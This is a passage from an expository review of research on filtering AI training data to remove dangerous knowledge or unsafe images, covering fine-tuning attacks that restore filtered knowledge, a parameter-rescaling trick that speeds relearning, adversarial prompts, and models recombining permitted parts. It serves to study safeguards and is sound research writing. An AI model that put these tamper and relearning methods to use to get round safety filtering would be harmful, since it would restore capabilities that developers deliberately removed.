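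Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than nine in ten documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which judges the text as a whole. Running the classifier takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

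The main results depend little on this second stage. For pretraining, the team used only the term list and removed every document it flagged, 8.4 per cent of the total. They compared filtering with and without the classifier only in midtraining. The "strong" filter again used the list alone and removed 9.4 per cent of documents, while the "weak" filter used both stages and removed 5.0 per cent. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. The baseline was an identical model trained on unfiltered data.

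Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25, so the team discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team found no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading.

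They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as the best earlier safeguards. In another test, the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, much as a business might innocently fine-tune on its own documents. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This fits the idea that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated articles can undo that suppression, but it can't teach a filtered model facts that the articles don't contain.

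Ten thousand steps is a modest obstacle in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

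A filtered model can also still use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defences protected against fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read the results without the model's help, so the model adds little danger there. This is less reassuring if the model is better than the person at combining the results.

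Adding false documents to midtraining gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The team made these documents by having a language model rewrite the scientific documents to include errors. Fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to pick up on hints in the test questions.

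### From documents to single words

Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they filtered weapons information out of Anthropic's pretraining data. They trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same amount of unfiltered data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model's margin on WMDP was small to begin with, so the experiment had little room to show a large effect. O'Brien's team also preferred to risk removing too much rather than too little, which may explain part of the difference.

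Of the classifiers Chen's team compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, was the most accurate on labelled test documents. Language models had written these documents because no real ones were available. But when the team added Sonnet as a second step after a smaller classifier, which worked well by itself, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained on everything. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A filter is also a learned system, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way as the model it is meant to protect.

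Filtering whole documents is also difficult because unwanted knowledge often sits in a sentence or two of an otherwise harmless document. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces them, so the model never reads them.

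The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they compared the two approaches while filtering between 3 and 50 per cent of the text. When both approaches worsened predictions of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened predictions of biology text less.

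Their main measure is the *compute slowdown*, the factor by which filtering makes training on medical text less efficient. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with blanked-out tokens, it was over 7,000, so an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering it was about 30. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations. Another model judged free answers to health questions to be at least ten times less correct with token filtering than the baseline's, while document filtering did less damage. In one answer, the model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Its missing knowledge shows up as confident, useless answers rather than refusals.

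Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions on that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without toxic text can't recognise insults this way, because it has seen all their words in innocent sentences. The medically filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily make them refuse one and discuss the other.

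The results on relearning are less one-sided. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to recover as a model that had undergone unlearning, but the model with filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. The advantage of document filtering over later safeguards is far smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies used different safeguards and measured recovery differently. Larger models also needed less training to relearn, in proportion to their original training. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of size could even reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few passages that a filter misses. It might also infer a removed fact from scattered hints.

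### Fast relearning with nothing left to find

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that the absence of information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. This complicates a natural explanation of the results in *Deep Ignorance*, that filtered models relearn slowly because the information isn't there. Rosati and colleagues measure information as *mutual information*, which is how much you can learn about one thing from another. If a developer deletes documents before training, and nothing else in the process depends on them, the finished parameters would be the same whatever those documents contained, so the mutual information between the parameters and the deleted documents is zero. The model may still have learned something about the subject from the permitted documents, since they can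 cover it too.

A guarantee of the form "if the information is zero, an attacker needs at least N training steps" has to hold for every model with zero information, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose a model multiplies its input x, which is always 1 or −1, by two parameters a and b. The attacker wants the model to output x, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)².

- If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the task. The slope of the loss with respect to a is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is perfect.
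- If a = 0 and b = 0, the output is again always 0. But both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes anything, and the model never learns.

The two models have identical outputs and reveal equally little, but one relearns in a single step and the other never relearns. Rosati and colleagues prove that relearning can take a single step after complete filtering, when training on the permitted data leaves the relevant parameter at its starting value. So N cannot be greater than one.

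The converse failure is also possible. In another construction, a model with a single parameter starting at zero trains once on a harmful example with the label 1 or −1, and then only on safe examples with the label 0. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter is 0.0005 or −0.0005 after fifty safe examples. The harmful example then has almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but the parameter's sign still reveals whether the label was 1 or −1.

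A similar effect occurs in large models. A transformer, the standard design for language models, compares words by multiplying two sets of parameters called queries and keys. Anyone with the parameters can multiply every query by 8 and divide every key by 8 without changing the model's outputs. Under plain gradient descent, however, the keys then learn as if their step size were 64 times larger, and the queries as if theirs were 64 times smaller. Rescaling takes one pass over the parameters and no data, so an attacker can choose whichever scaling makes the model learn fastest.

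Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions and held back another 100 for testing. They trained each model three times, for 293 steps each time, with the questions in different orders.

| Model | Query scaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions |
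|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it slower than the filtered one. In a single run on a much smaller model that had undergone unlearning, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25.

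The paper's experiment is too limited to support the conclusion in its introduction that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artefact of how the parameters were scaled. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model, but the team never sped up the unfiltered model. Their attack was also short, and it trained the models on test questions rather than on 300 million tokens of science. A model can learn from such questions to pick the longest answer, and a model that did only that would score 46 per cent on the full test, about what the unscaled filtered model got. With only 100 held-back questions, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance.

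The paper's discussion section is more careful, limiting the result to certification and allowing that filtering may still slow an attack. On that reading, the theorem holds, but the figure of 10,000 steps measures only particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might beat it. Rosati and colleagues also say that their results don't remove the limits that missing information places on a model in use. For example, an attacker still needs a source for the shop's combination in order to relearn it.

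### Models that stop at a date

Historical facts are a safer way to test whether a model lacks the knowledge excluded from its training data. Election results and the names of battles are detailed, largely arbitrary and harmless, and a developer can exclude them by training only on text from before a given date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents such a model. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to the developers' download page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm). The page also offers a comparison model trained on modern text, with the same design and training effort.

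One test for missing knowledge is to measure the probability a model assigns to short descriptions of events from different years. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the developers' finding that these probabilities fall after talkie's cutoff, most markedly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then level off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese model, points out that a change like this needs a control. Some descriptions may be harder for any model to predict, whatever its training data.

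*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds a direct test of recall. Its developers trained a model, TypewriterLM, on text from before 1913 and asked it and similar models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The results generally matched the models' cutoffs, but the developers say the test cannot rule out leaks of later text into the training data. A model that can recall few events from before its cutoff will also fail on later ones, whether or not there was a leak. The models' surprise at events began to rise shortly before the cutoffs as well as after them, perhaps because little had yet been written about the most recent events.

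Some later information still gets in. According to AI Beat's *talkie 1930 vintage llm* (2026), talkie's developers acknowledge that it has some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War. Roosevelt was governor of New York before 1931, so his name could come from text of that period, but knowledge of the war is harder to explain that way. A filter that checks the date on a library record will miss later text if the library lists a later edition under its original date or if a modern editor has added an introduction.

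Later training can also reintroduce modern influences that the pretraining data excluded. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes applying the date limit to the fine-tuning conversations as well as the pretraining text, and checking whether someone could have written each conversation using only knowledge from before 2000. Talkie's developers took their fine-tuning examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a modern language model to judge Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning. Talkie could well pick up modern tastes from the judge's scores, though it is unlikely to learn many facts from them.

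A developer who only wants a model to write in the style of a period has an easier task. *Lüshi-1840* mentions MonadGPT, whose developer fine-tuned a modern model instead of training one from scratch, and says that MonadGPT therefore has no cutoff in the relevant sense. Fine-tuning can give such a model an older style, but users may still be able to draw out everything it learned in pretraining about the centuries since.

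## New combinations of permitted parts

A filter works on whole examples, such as a picture or a document. A model learns smaller things from them, such as what red looks like, what a sphere looks like and how colours go with shapes, and can combine these into something no training example contains. So even a perfect filter may leave a model able to produce what the filter removed.

### Red spheres

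Suppose a developer wants an image generator that never draws a red sphere, so they train it on captioned pictures of red cubes and blue spheres but no red spheres. If the model has learned "red" as a colour and "sphere" as a shape, it can combine them when a user asks for a red sphere.

With only these two kinds of picture, the model may not have learned that. Every red thing is a cube, so "red" could just as well mean "cube-shaped". Adding blue cubes removes the ambiguity, because the model then sees colour and shape each change while the other stays the same. Adding this acceptable kind of picture therefore makes the forbidden kind easier to draw. The earlier bound on bad outputs doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the kinds of request that occur in training.

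Some properties do hold under every recombination. If no training picture contains any red, no rearrangement of their contents will either. Banning only red spheres doesn't give the same guarantee, because it restricts a combination and leaves its parts available. With ten colours and ten shapes there are 100 combinations, and the 99 that remain after the ban still include every colour and every shape, so a model can rebuild all 100. In general, a property is safe under every recombination only if the permitted set consists of every pairing of some list of colours with some list of shapes. To exclude red spheres that way, the developer has to exclude everything red or every sphere, and either choice leaves 90 combinations.

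The same thing happens in text. The shop's archive may contain polite promises of a refund and polite letters about sale goods, all of them correct. A model trained on the archive could combine the two and promise a refund on sale goods, which could be a costly mistake.

### How well image models recombine

Most of the controlled evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a prompt. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training set had four of the eight combinations, a starting one and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The model learned those four first, then the combinations one change away from the training set. It learned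 the small blue triangle, two changes away, last, and suddenly began to draw it at around the fortieth pass through the data.

The ability to produce new combinations appears suddenly because a picture is correct only if all three attributes are correct, so the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each attribute right half the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right 12.5 per cent of the time. If it gets each attribute right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all three right 73 per cent of the time. A developer who tests for a forbidden combination early in training, or on a weaker model, could therefore find that the model almost never produces it, even when the model has nearly learned the separate attributes.

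Recombination failed when the training data tied attributes together. In one arrangement, a certain attribute value appeared only in pictures of triangles, and the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this, and sometimes made the model forget what it had learned. Okawa and colleagues also varied how many pictures of a combination the training set contained. About ten were enough for the model to learn to change colour, while changing shape took more and began only above a threshold. They suggest that a filter may not need to be perfect if it leaves too few examples to learn from. This can help only if the rest of the training data doesn't teach the same parts.

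In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied scenes with several objects. One of their datasets paired spheres in ten colours with cubes in ten colours. They withheld up to eight diagonals of the ten-by-ten grid of pairs, but kept the number of training pictures about the same and still included every colour. The models got worse at generating the missing pairs as more were withheld, until their performance collapsed. New pairings of two colours were the easiest to generate, those of a colour with a number of objects were harder, and those of a colour with a spatial position were hardest.

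Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, that the variety of combinations mattered more than the amount of data. Models trained on many combinations, with a few examples of each, did better on new combinations than models trained on many examples of a few. This is a problem for safety filters, because they usually remove a small part of a large and varied dataset and leave data that is close to ideal for learning to recombine parts.

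Models were much worse at going beyond the range of a single attribute. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew intermediate sizes correctly 97 per cent of the time and sizes outside the range 52 per cent of the time. It succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. A model trained on pictures of two to seven circles often drew between one and three when asked for none. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. Removing a whole range of values therefore seems to offer more protection than removing a combination, though not reliably. The team also trained ten models, differing only in their random seeds, to draw arrows, and tested them at angles outside the training range. Four succeeded at every angle, and three failed badly near the most distant one.

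A model's design and training captions also affect how well it combines parts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that models trained to predict continuous values recombine facial attributes better than models trained to predict discrete codes, and that recombination improves when the training captions describe every relevant attribute. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) studied models that had to draw more objects than any training picture contained. In the models that succeeded, each region of the picture depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request, so the model could handle each object separately. When Bradley forced a failing model to work this way, it succeeded. Developers want detailed captions and designs that recombine parts well for ordinary use,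 but both also make forbidden combinations easier to produce.

### Unsafe pictures from safe training sets

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect of filtering on a larger image generator. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model, PRX, on training sets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. The images came from a pool of 7.94 million made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 1.2 per cent of the pool, about 96,000 images, as unsafe in nine categories such as violence, nudity and weapons. The team removed all the flagged images from one training set and repeated them in others to raise their share.

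Each finished model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts written to elicit unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard then assessed the results.

| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe training images, with repeats | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, ordinary prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
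| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

On ordinary prompts, about 1 per cent of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training set, so a developer who tested only ordinary use would see no benefit from filtering. On adversarial prompts, cutting unsafe images from 5 per cent of the training set to none reduced unsafe outputs by only about a third. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality on three standard measures.

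When 1.2 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 20.6 per cent of the model's outputs were unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues describe as a seventeen-fold amplification. This description is misleading. Nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial, and the model trained without unsafe images already produced 16.6 per cent unsafe outputs, so the unsafe images added four percentage points.

Experiments with smaller training sets tested the effects of the proportion and the number of unsafe images separately. A model trained on 96,000 unsafe images mixed into 7.94 million pictures produced 20.6 per cent unsafe outputs, compared with 26.2 per cent when the same images were mixed into one million. Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2 per cent made no significant difference. The model trained on 100,000 pictures did worse than the proportion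 of unsafe images would predict, perhaps because the set was too small and uniform to train a good model.

Every model trained on 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so a model with a higher proportion of unsafe images also trained on unsafe images more often. To check whether this mattered, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6 per cent unsafe images, which gave it about as many views of unsafe images as the 1.2 per cent model. Its rate stayed flat during the extra training and ended at 18.8 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the 1.2 per cent model on the same prompts. This suggests that the proportion is the cause, although the gap is small and the team did the longer run only once.

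### Where the remaining 16.6 per cent comes from

Friedrich and colleagues infer that the model combines parts of safe pictures into unsafe ones. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so its strength depends on how well they ruled those out.

LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe training images. At least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0 per cent of the pictures in the supposedly clean set. The team considers this far too little to explain the result, but they also found that 1.2 per cent was enough to add four percentage points to the rate of unsafe outputs. When they trained a model only on pictures that all four classifiers passed, discarding another 14.7 per cent of the set, the rate fell to 13.6 per cent. Missed images might therefore account for about three points, leaving most of the unsafe outputs unexplained.

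Even that three-point difference between two runs could be chance, because training the 0 per cent model from five different random seeds gave average rates between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent. The uncertainty may be larger than the paper states. In its grid of 25 measurements for each training set, the first row is identical to the first column, which suggests that some values are copies.

Replacing the synthetic pictures with 1.5 million real photographs from the web, filtered by LlavaGuard, raised the rate to 23.1 per cent, well outside that range. The problem is therefore not peculiar to synthetic images. Composition would explain the increase if photographs contain a wider variety of people, objects and settings, but the increase may instead arise because more realistic pictures are easier for a classifier to recognise as unsafe.

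The classifier that judges the outputs can also be wrong. The 0 per cent model's rate ranges from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent across four classifiers. The rate rises with contamination under all four, so that finding is secure, but the 0 per cent model's true rate is uncertain. A quarter of the way through training, this model scored 33.5 per cent in one run and 28.8 in another, and both runs ended near 15.6. The partly trained model probably draws bodies badly, and the classifier mistakes some of the distortions for injury or nudity. It is unlikely to be better than the finished model at composing unsafe scenes. The finished model may still produce some of these distortions. Its low rate on ordinary prompts doesn't rule this out, because adversarial prompts call for the kinds of picture where a distortion would look worst. People could settle the matter by looking through a sample of the flagged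 pictures.

The text encoder is another possible source. PRX uses a separate, frozen model called T5-Gemma to turn each prompt into numbers, and nobody filtered T5-Gemma's training data. The team retrained PRX with CLIP as the encoder, and again with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP altered to weaken its unsafe associations. With no unsafe training images, the rate was 14.7 per cent with CLIP and 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP. CLIP and SafeCLIP have the same design, so the difference suggests that unsafe associations in the encoder account for about a third of CLIP's rate.

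The team also found and removed a single direction in T5-Gemma's numbers that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, but the rate didn't fall. So the encoder's contribution doesn't depend on that one direction, though the relevant information could be spread over many directions.

The encoder and composition explanations are compatible. An encoder trained on a wide range of text may represent "a pool of blood" as something close to "a pool of dark red liquid", which the image model can draw using what it learned from pictures of wine. Training also used other pretrained vision networks to compare the model's pictures with the originals, and these could also have brought in outside knowledge.

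The results by category give some support to the idea that models combine permitted parts into unsafe images. Sexual content and nudity tracked the share of unsafe training images most closely, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. A model has to learn to draw a naked body, but a humiliating scene may contain only ordinary people and objects. Images of weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images in the original set but added only 0.8 of the four points, perhaps because the safe images still include kitchen knives and toy guns.

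A direct test would use a harmless combination, such as dogs in hats. It would remove every training picture that contains both, keep all the other pictures of dogs and hats, and then ask the model for a dog in a hat. Friedrich and colleagues did not run this test. The experiments with coloured shapes show that diffusion models can produce combinations missing from their training data, so composition probably explains some of the floor, but nobody knows how much.

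The average rate also understates how easily a user who wants an unsafe picture can get one. The team had the 0 per cent model generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. For 57 per cent of the prompts, none of the pictures was unsafe. For 40 per cent, some were, and for 2 per cent, all were. A user who tried each prompt 16 times would therefore have got at least one unsafe picture from more than two-fifths of them.

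### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

The team then fine-tuned each model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Every model became less safe. The 0 per cent model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, while the rates of the other models trained on about eight million pictures rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The 0 per cent model was still the safest, but its lead over the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

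The fine-tuning data contained no unsafe pictures, so the increase must come from something the model had already learned or from how the classifier labels its pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more capable and its pictures more realistic. If so, a model that could draw only part of an unsafe scene can now complete it, much as the small blue triangle appeared once the last attribute had been learned.

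Overtraining is not the main cause. The model did go through the same pictures about 1,600 times, and when the team applied this schedule to the SafeCLIP model, its pictures deteriorated into artefacts that set off the classifier. But a run with one-twentieth of the steps again raised the T5-Gemma model's rate by 8.7 points, and raised the SafeCLIP model's from 9.2 to 18.6 per cent.

### A city worked out from its distances

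In text, the parts can be pieces of evidence that together imply a fact the training data doesn't state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could recover a fact that a developer had removed from its training data, using hints scattered across the remaining documents. As a harmless test case, they called Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

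Knowing only that a city is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney places it somewhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows this to the two points where two circles cross, and a third usually settles which one it is. The model had to combine evidence from many training examples, none of which were in its prompt, without writing out any reasoning. When asked to name the city, it was right 56 per cent of the time. When offered a choice of foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

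The ability extended beyond geography to simple functions, such as adding 14. After training on individual inputs and outputs, the model could often state the rule and work out the input from an output. Models trained on single coin tosses differed in their estimates of the coin's bias, and for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models these estimates correctly showed whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Combining two learned functions was much harder, and the model beat the baseline by only 6 points.

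Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because it would require far more complex inferences. Their datasets also made the task easier, with thousands of examples about each hidden fact and usually a label linking them. In ordinary pretraining data, the hints would be fewer and mixed with irrelevant text.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both, although the two models may differ in more than size. Both are several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models, which commonly write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that can reason at length relies less on training to connect separate facts, because it can recall them and work out what they imply while answering. The filters for technical knowledge described earlier remove documents that state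 or discuss a subject, but they may leave in place separate facts that imply something about it.

### Playing better than the examples

Recombination can also make a model better than anything in its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. The records contained only the moves and results, not the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players in its training data.

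The improvement depends on how the model chooses its moves. Suppose ten players each find the best move in a position four times in ten, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. In their combined records, the best move appears 40 per cent of the time and each mistake 6 per cent. A model that draws moves in these proportions plays no better than the players, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best one every time. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*, and lower values favour the most probable outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that reproduces the proportions exactly cannot beat its best source, because its score is the average of its sources' scores.

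Low temperature helps only if the sources make different mistakes. If six of the ten players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. The team suspects that this is why the third model failed to improve, since players rated up to 1500 varied less in their choice of moves than weaker players did. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage. Perhaps no weak player ever played a whole game without a blunder, even though weak players often make each of the moves in such a game.

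A low temperature could partly replace the shop's filter. Even in the unfiltered archive, the most common reply to a complaint about a late parcel was an apology, so a model trained on it would, at low temperature, always apologise and never reply rudely. But if most staff answered abusive letters rudely, the same setting would make the model answer those letters rudely every time.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes removing errors from two other ways a model can surpass its training data. A model can draw on different specialists for different questions, provided each specialist wrote mostly about their own subject. It can also combine what several specialists know to answer a question none of them could, which requires varied data that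 includes examples of knowledge being combined. Combining knowledge is the ability that would let a model rebuild a fact that a filter had removed.

### Choosing what to remove

A developer who wants to prevent a combination can remove examples of it, which sacrifices little other data but leaves the parts in the training set. Removing one of the parts is more secure, but it also removes every innocent use of that part. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes an extreme case. Removing every picture of a person would be enough to prevent direct misuse of an image generator to produce such material, but the resulting model would be far less general than any existing commercial or open model.

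Removing a part from the training data works best when the forbidden outputs need that part and few other outputs do. Nudity comes close to this for many image generators, which fits the strong effect that filtering had on it in *No Safe Dose*. Humiliation has no such part, so to prevent it this way a developer would have to remove people or most of what they do together. A developer could instead withhold a large share of all combinations, which Jeong and colleagues found weakens a model's ability to recombine parts. But this would also make the model worse at producing the combinations that users want.

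When removing facts from the training data, the developer has to consider what the remaining documents imply. Deleting every sentence that identifies City 50337 achieves little if its distances from three other cities remain, because those are enough to locate it. Even two distances narrow the location to two points, and one of them may be in the sea and so can be ruled out.

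## What passes the filter along with the property

A model can rebuild a forbidden combination because the filter leaves the parts in the training data. A filter can also change the training set in ways its designers did not intend. It checks the visible features of one example at a time, so it can shift the balance of the whole set even if it rejects no example by mistake. Every example that passes also adds its other features to the set.

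### Fewer pictures of women

An early case was DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, the filter made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "man" would have made up 52 per cent of their combined uses afterwards.

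OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version of the generator, gives two possible reasons. Sexual pictures online show women more often than men, so even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have learned to flag harmless pictures of women.

OpenAI corrected the balance by reweighting the remaining pictures. If a filter deletes 14 of every 100 pictures of women, counting each remaining one as 1.16 pictures restores the total. The Decoder reports that after reweighting, the changes in frequency were about 1 per cent and −1 per cent. But the remaining pictures may not resemble the deleted ones. If the filter removed mostly beach scenes, giving extra weight to office portraits restores the number of women but not the beach scenes. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the filters and added other safeguards around the model. Loosening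 the filters enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against women.

### Lucky successes

A developer who keeps only successful demonstrations also keeps the reckless ones that happened to turn out well. Suppose a company wants to train a self-driving van on 200 recorded trips. On 100 trips the driver kept to the speed limit, arriving on time 80 times and late 20 times. On the other 100 the driver raced, arriving on time 95 times and crashing 5 times. The company keeps the 175 trips that ended on time, which raises the share of racing in the data from 50 to 54 per cent. A van that copies these trips exactly, on the same roads, will crash on 2.7 per cent of its trips, compared with 2.5 per cent for the drivers.

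No training trip contains a crash, and the van copies the data perfectly, yet it crashes more often than the drivers did. The earlier bound on bad outputs doesn't rule this out because it covers only the model's outputs, here steering and braking, and a safe arrival also depends on traffic and luck. The filter did reduce late arrivals, from 10 per cent of the drivers' trips to 9 per cent of the van's. But it treated late arrivals and crashes the same, by discarding both.

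A stricter filter can do more damage. Suppose players choose between a certain £50 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £200. If a developer keeps only the games that paid more than £100, every remaining player bought a ticket. A model trained on those games will always buy one too, and will win £20 on average when it could have had £50. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses this problem for models that choose actions by imitating games with a requested score. It proposes grouping games so that luck doesn't determine the group, and judging each group by its average result. The ticket would then count as worth £20, whatever any single player won.

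Reasoning has the same problem when a filter checks only the final answer. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard questions with four options each. It works out 40 answers properly and guesses the other 960, getting about 240 of those right. The filter keeps 280 solutions, and in 86 per cent of them the reasoning doesn't support the answer. On easier questions, where the model works out 900 answers and guesses 100, fewer than 3 per cent of the kept solutions are lucky guesses. The bad reasoning is concentrated in the hardest part of the training set, where the model most needs good examples. Asking for an answer that is hard to guess, such as a six-digit number, removes most of the lucky guesses.

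### A preference passed on in numbers

Developers often train one model, the *student*, on outputs of another, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from outputs that show no visible sign of it. *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

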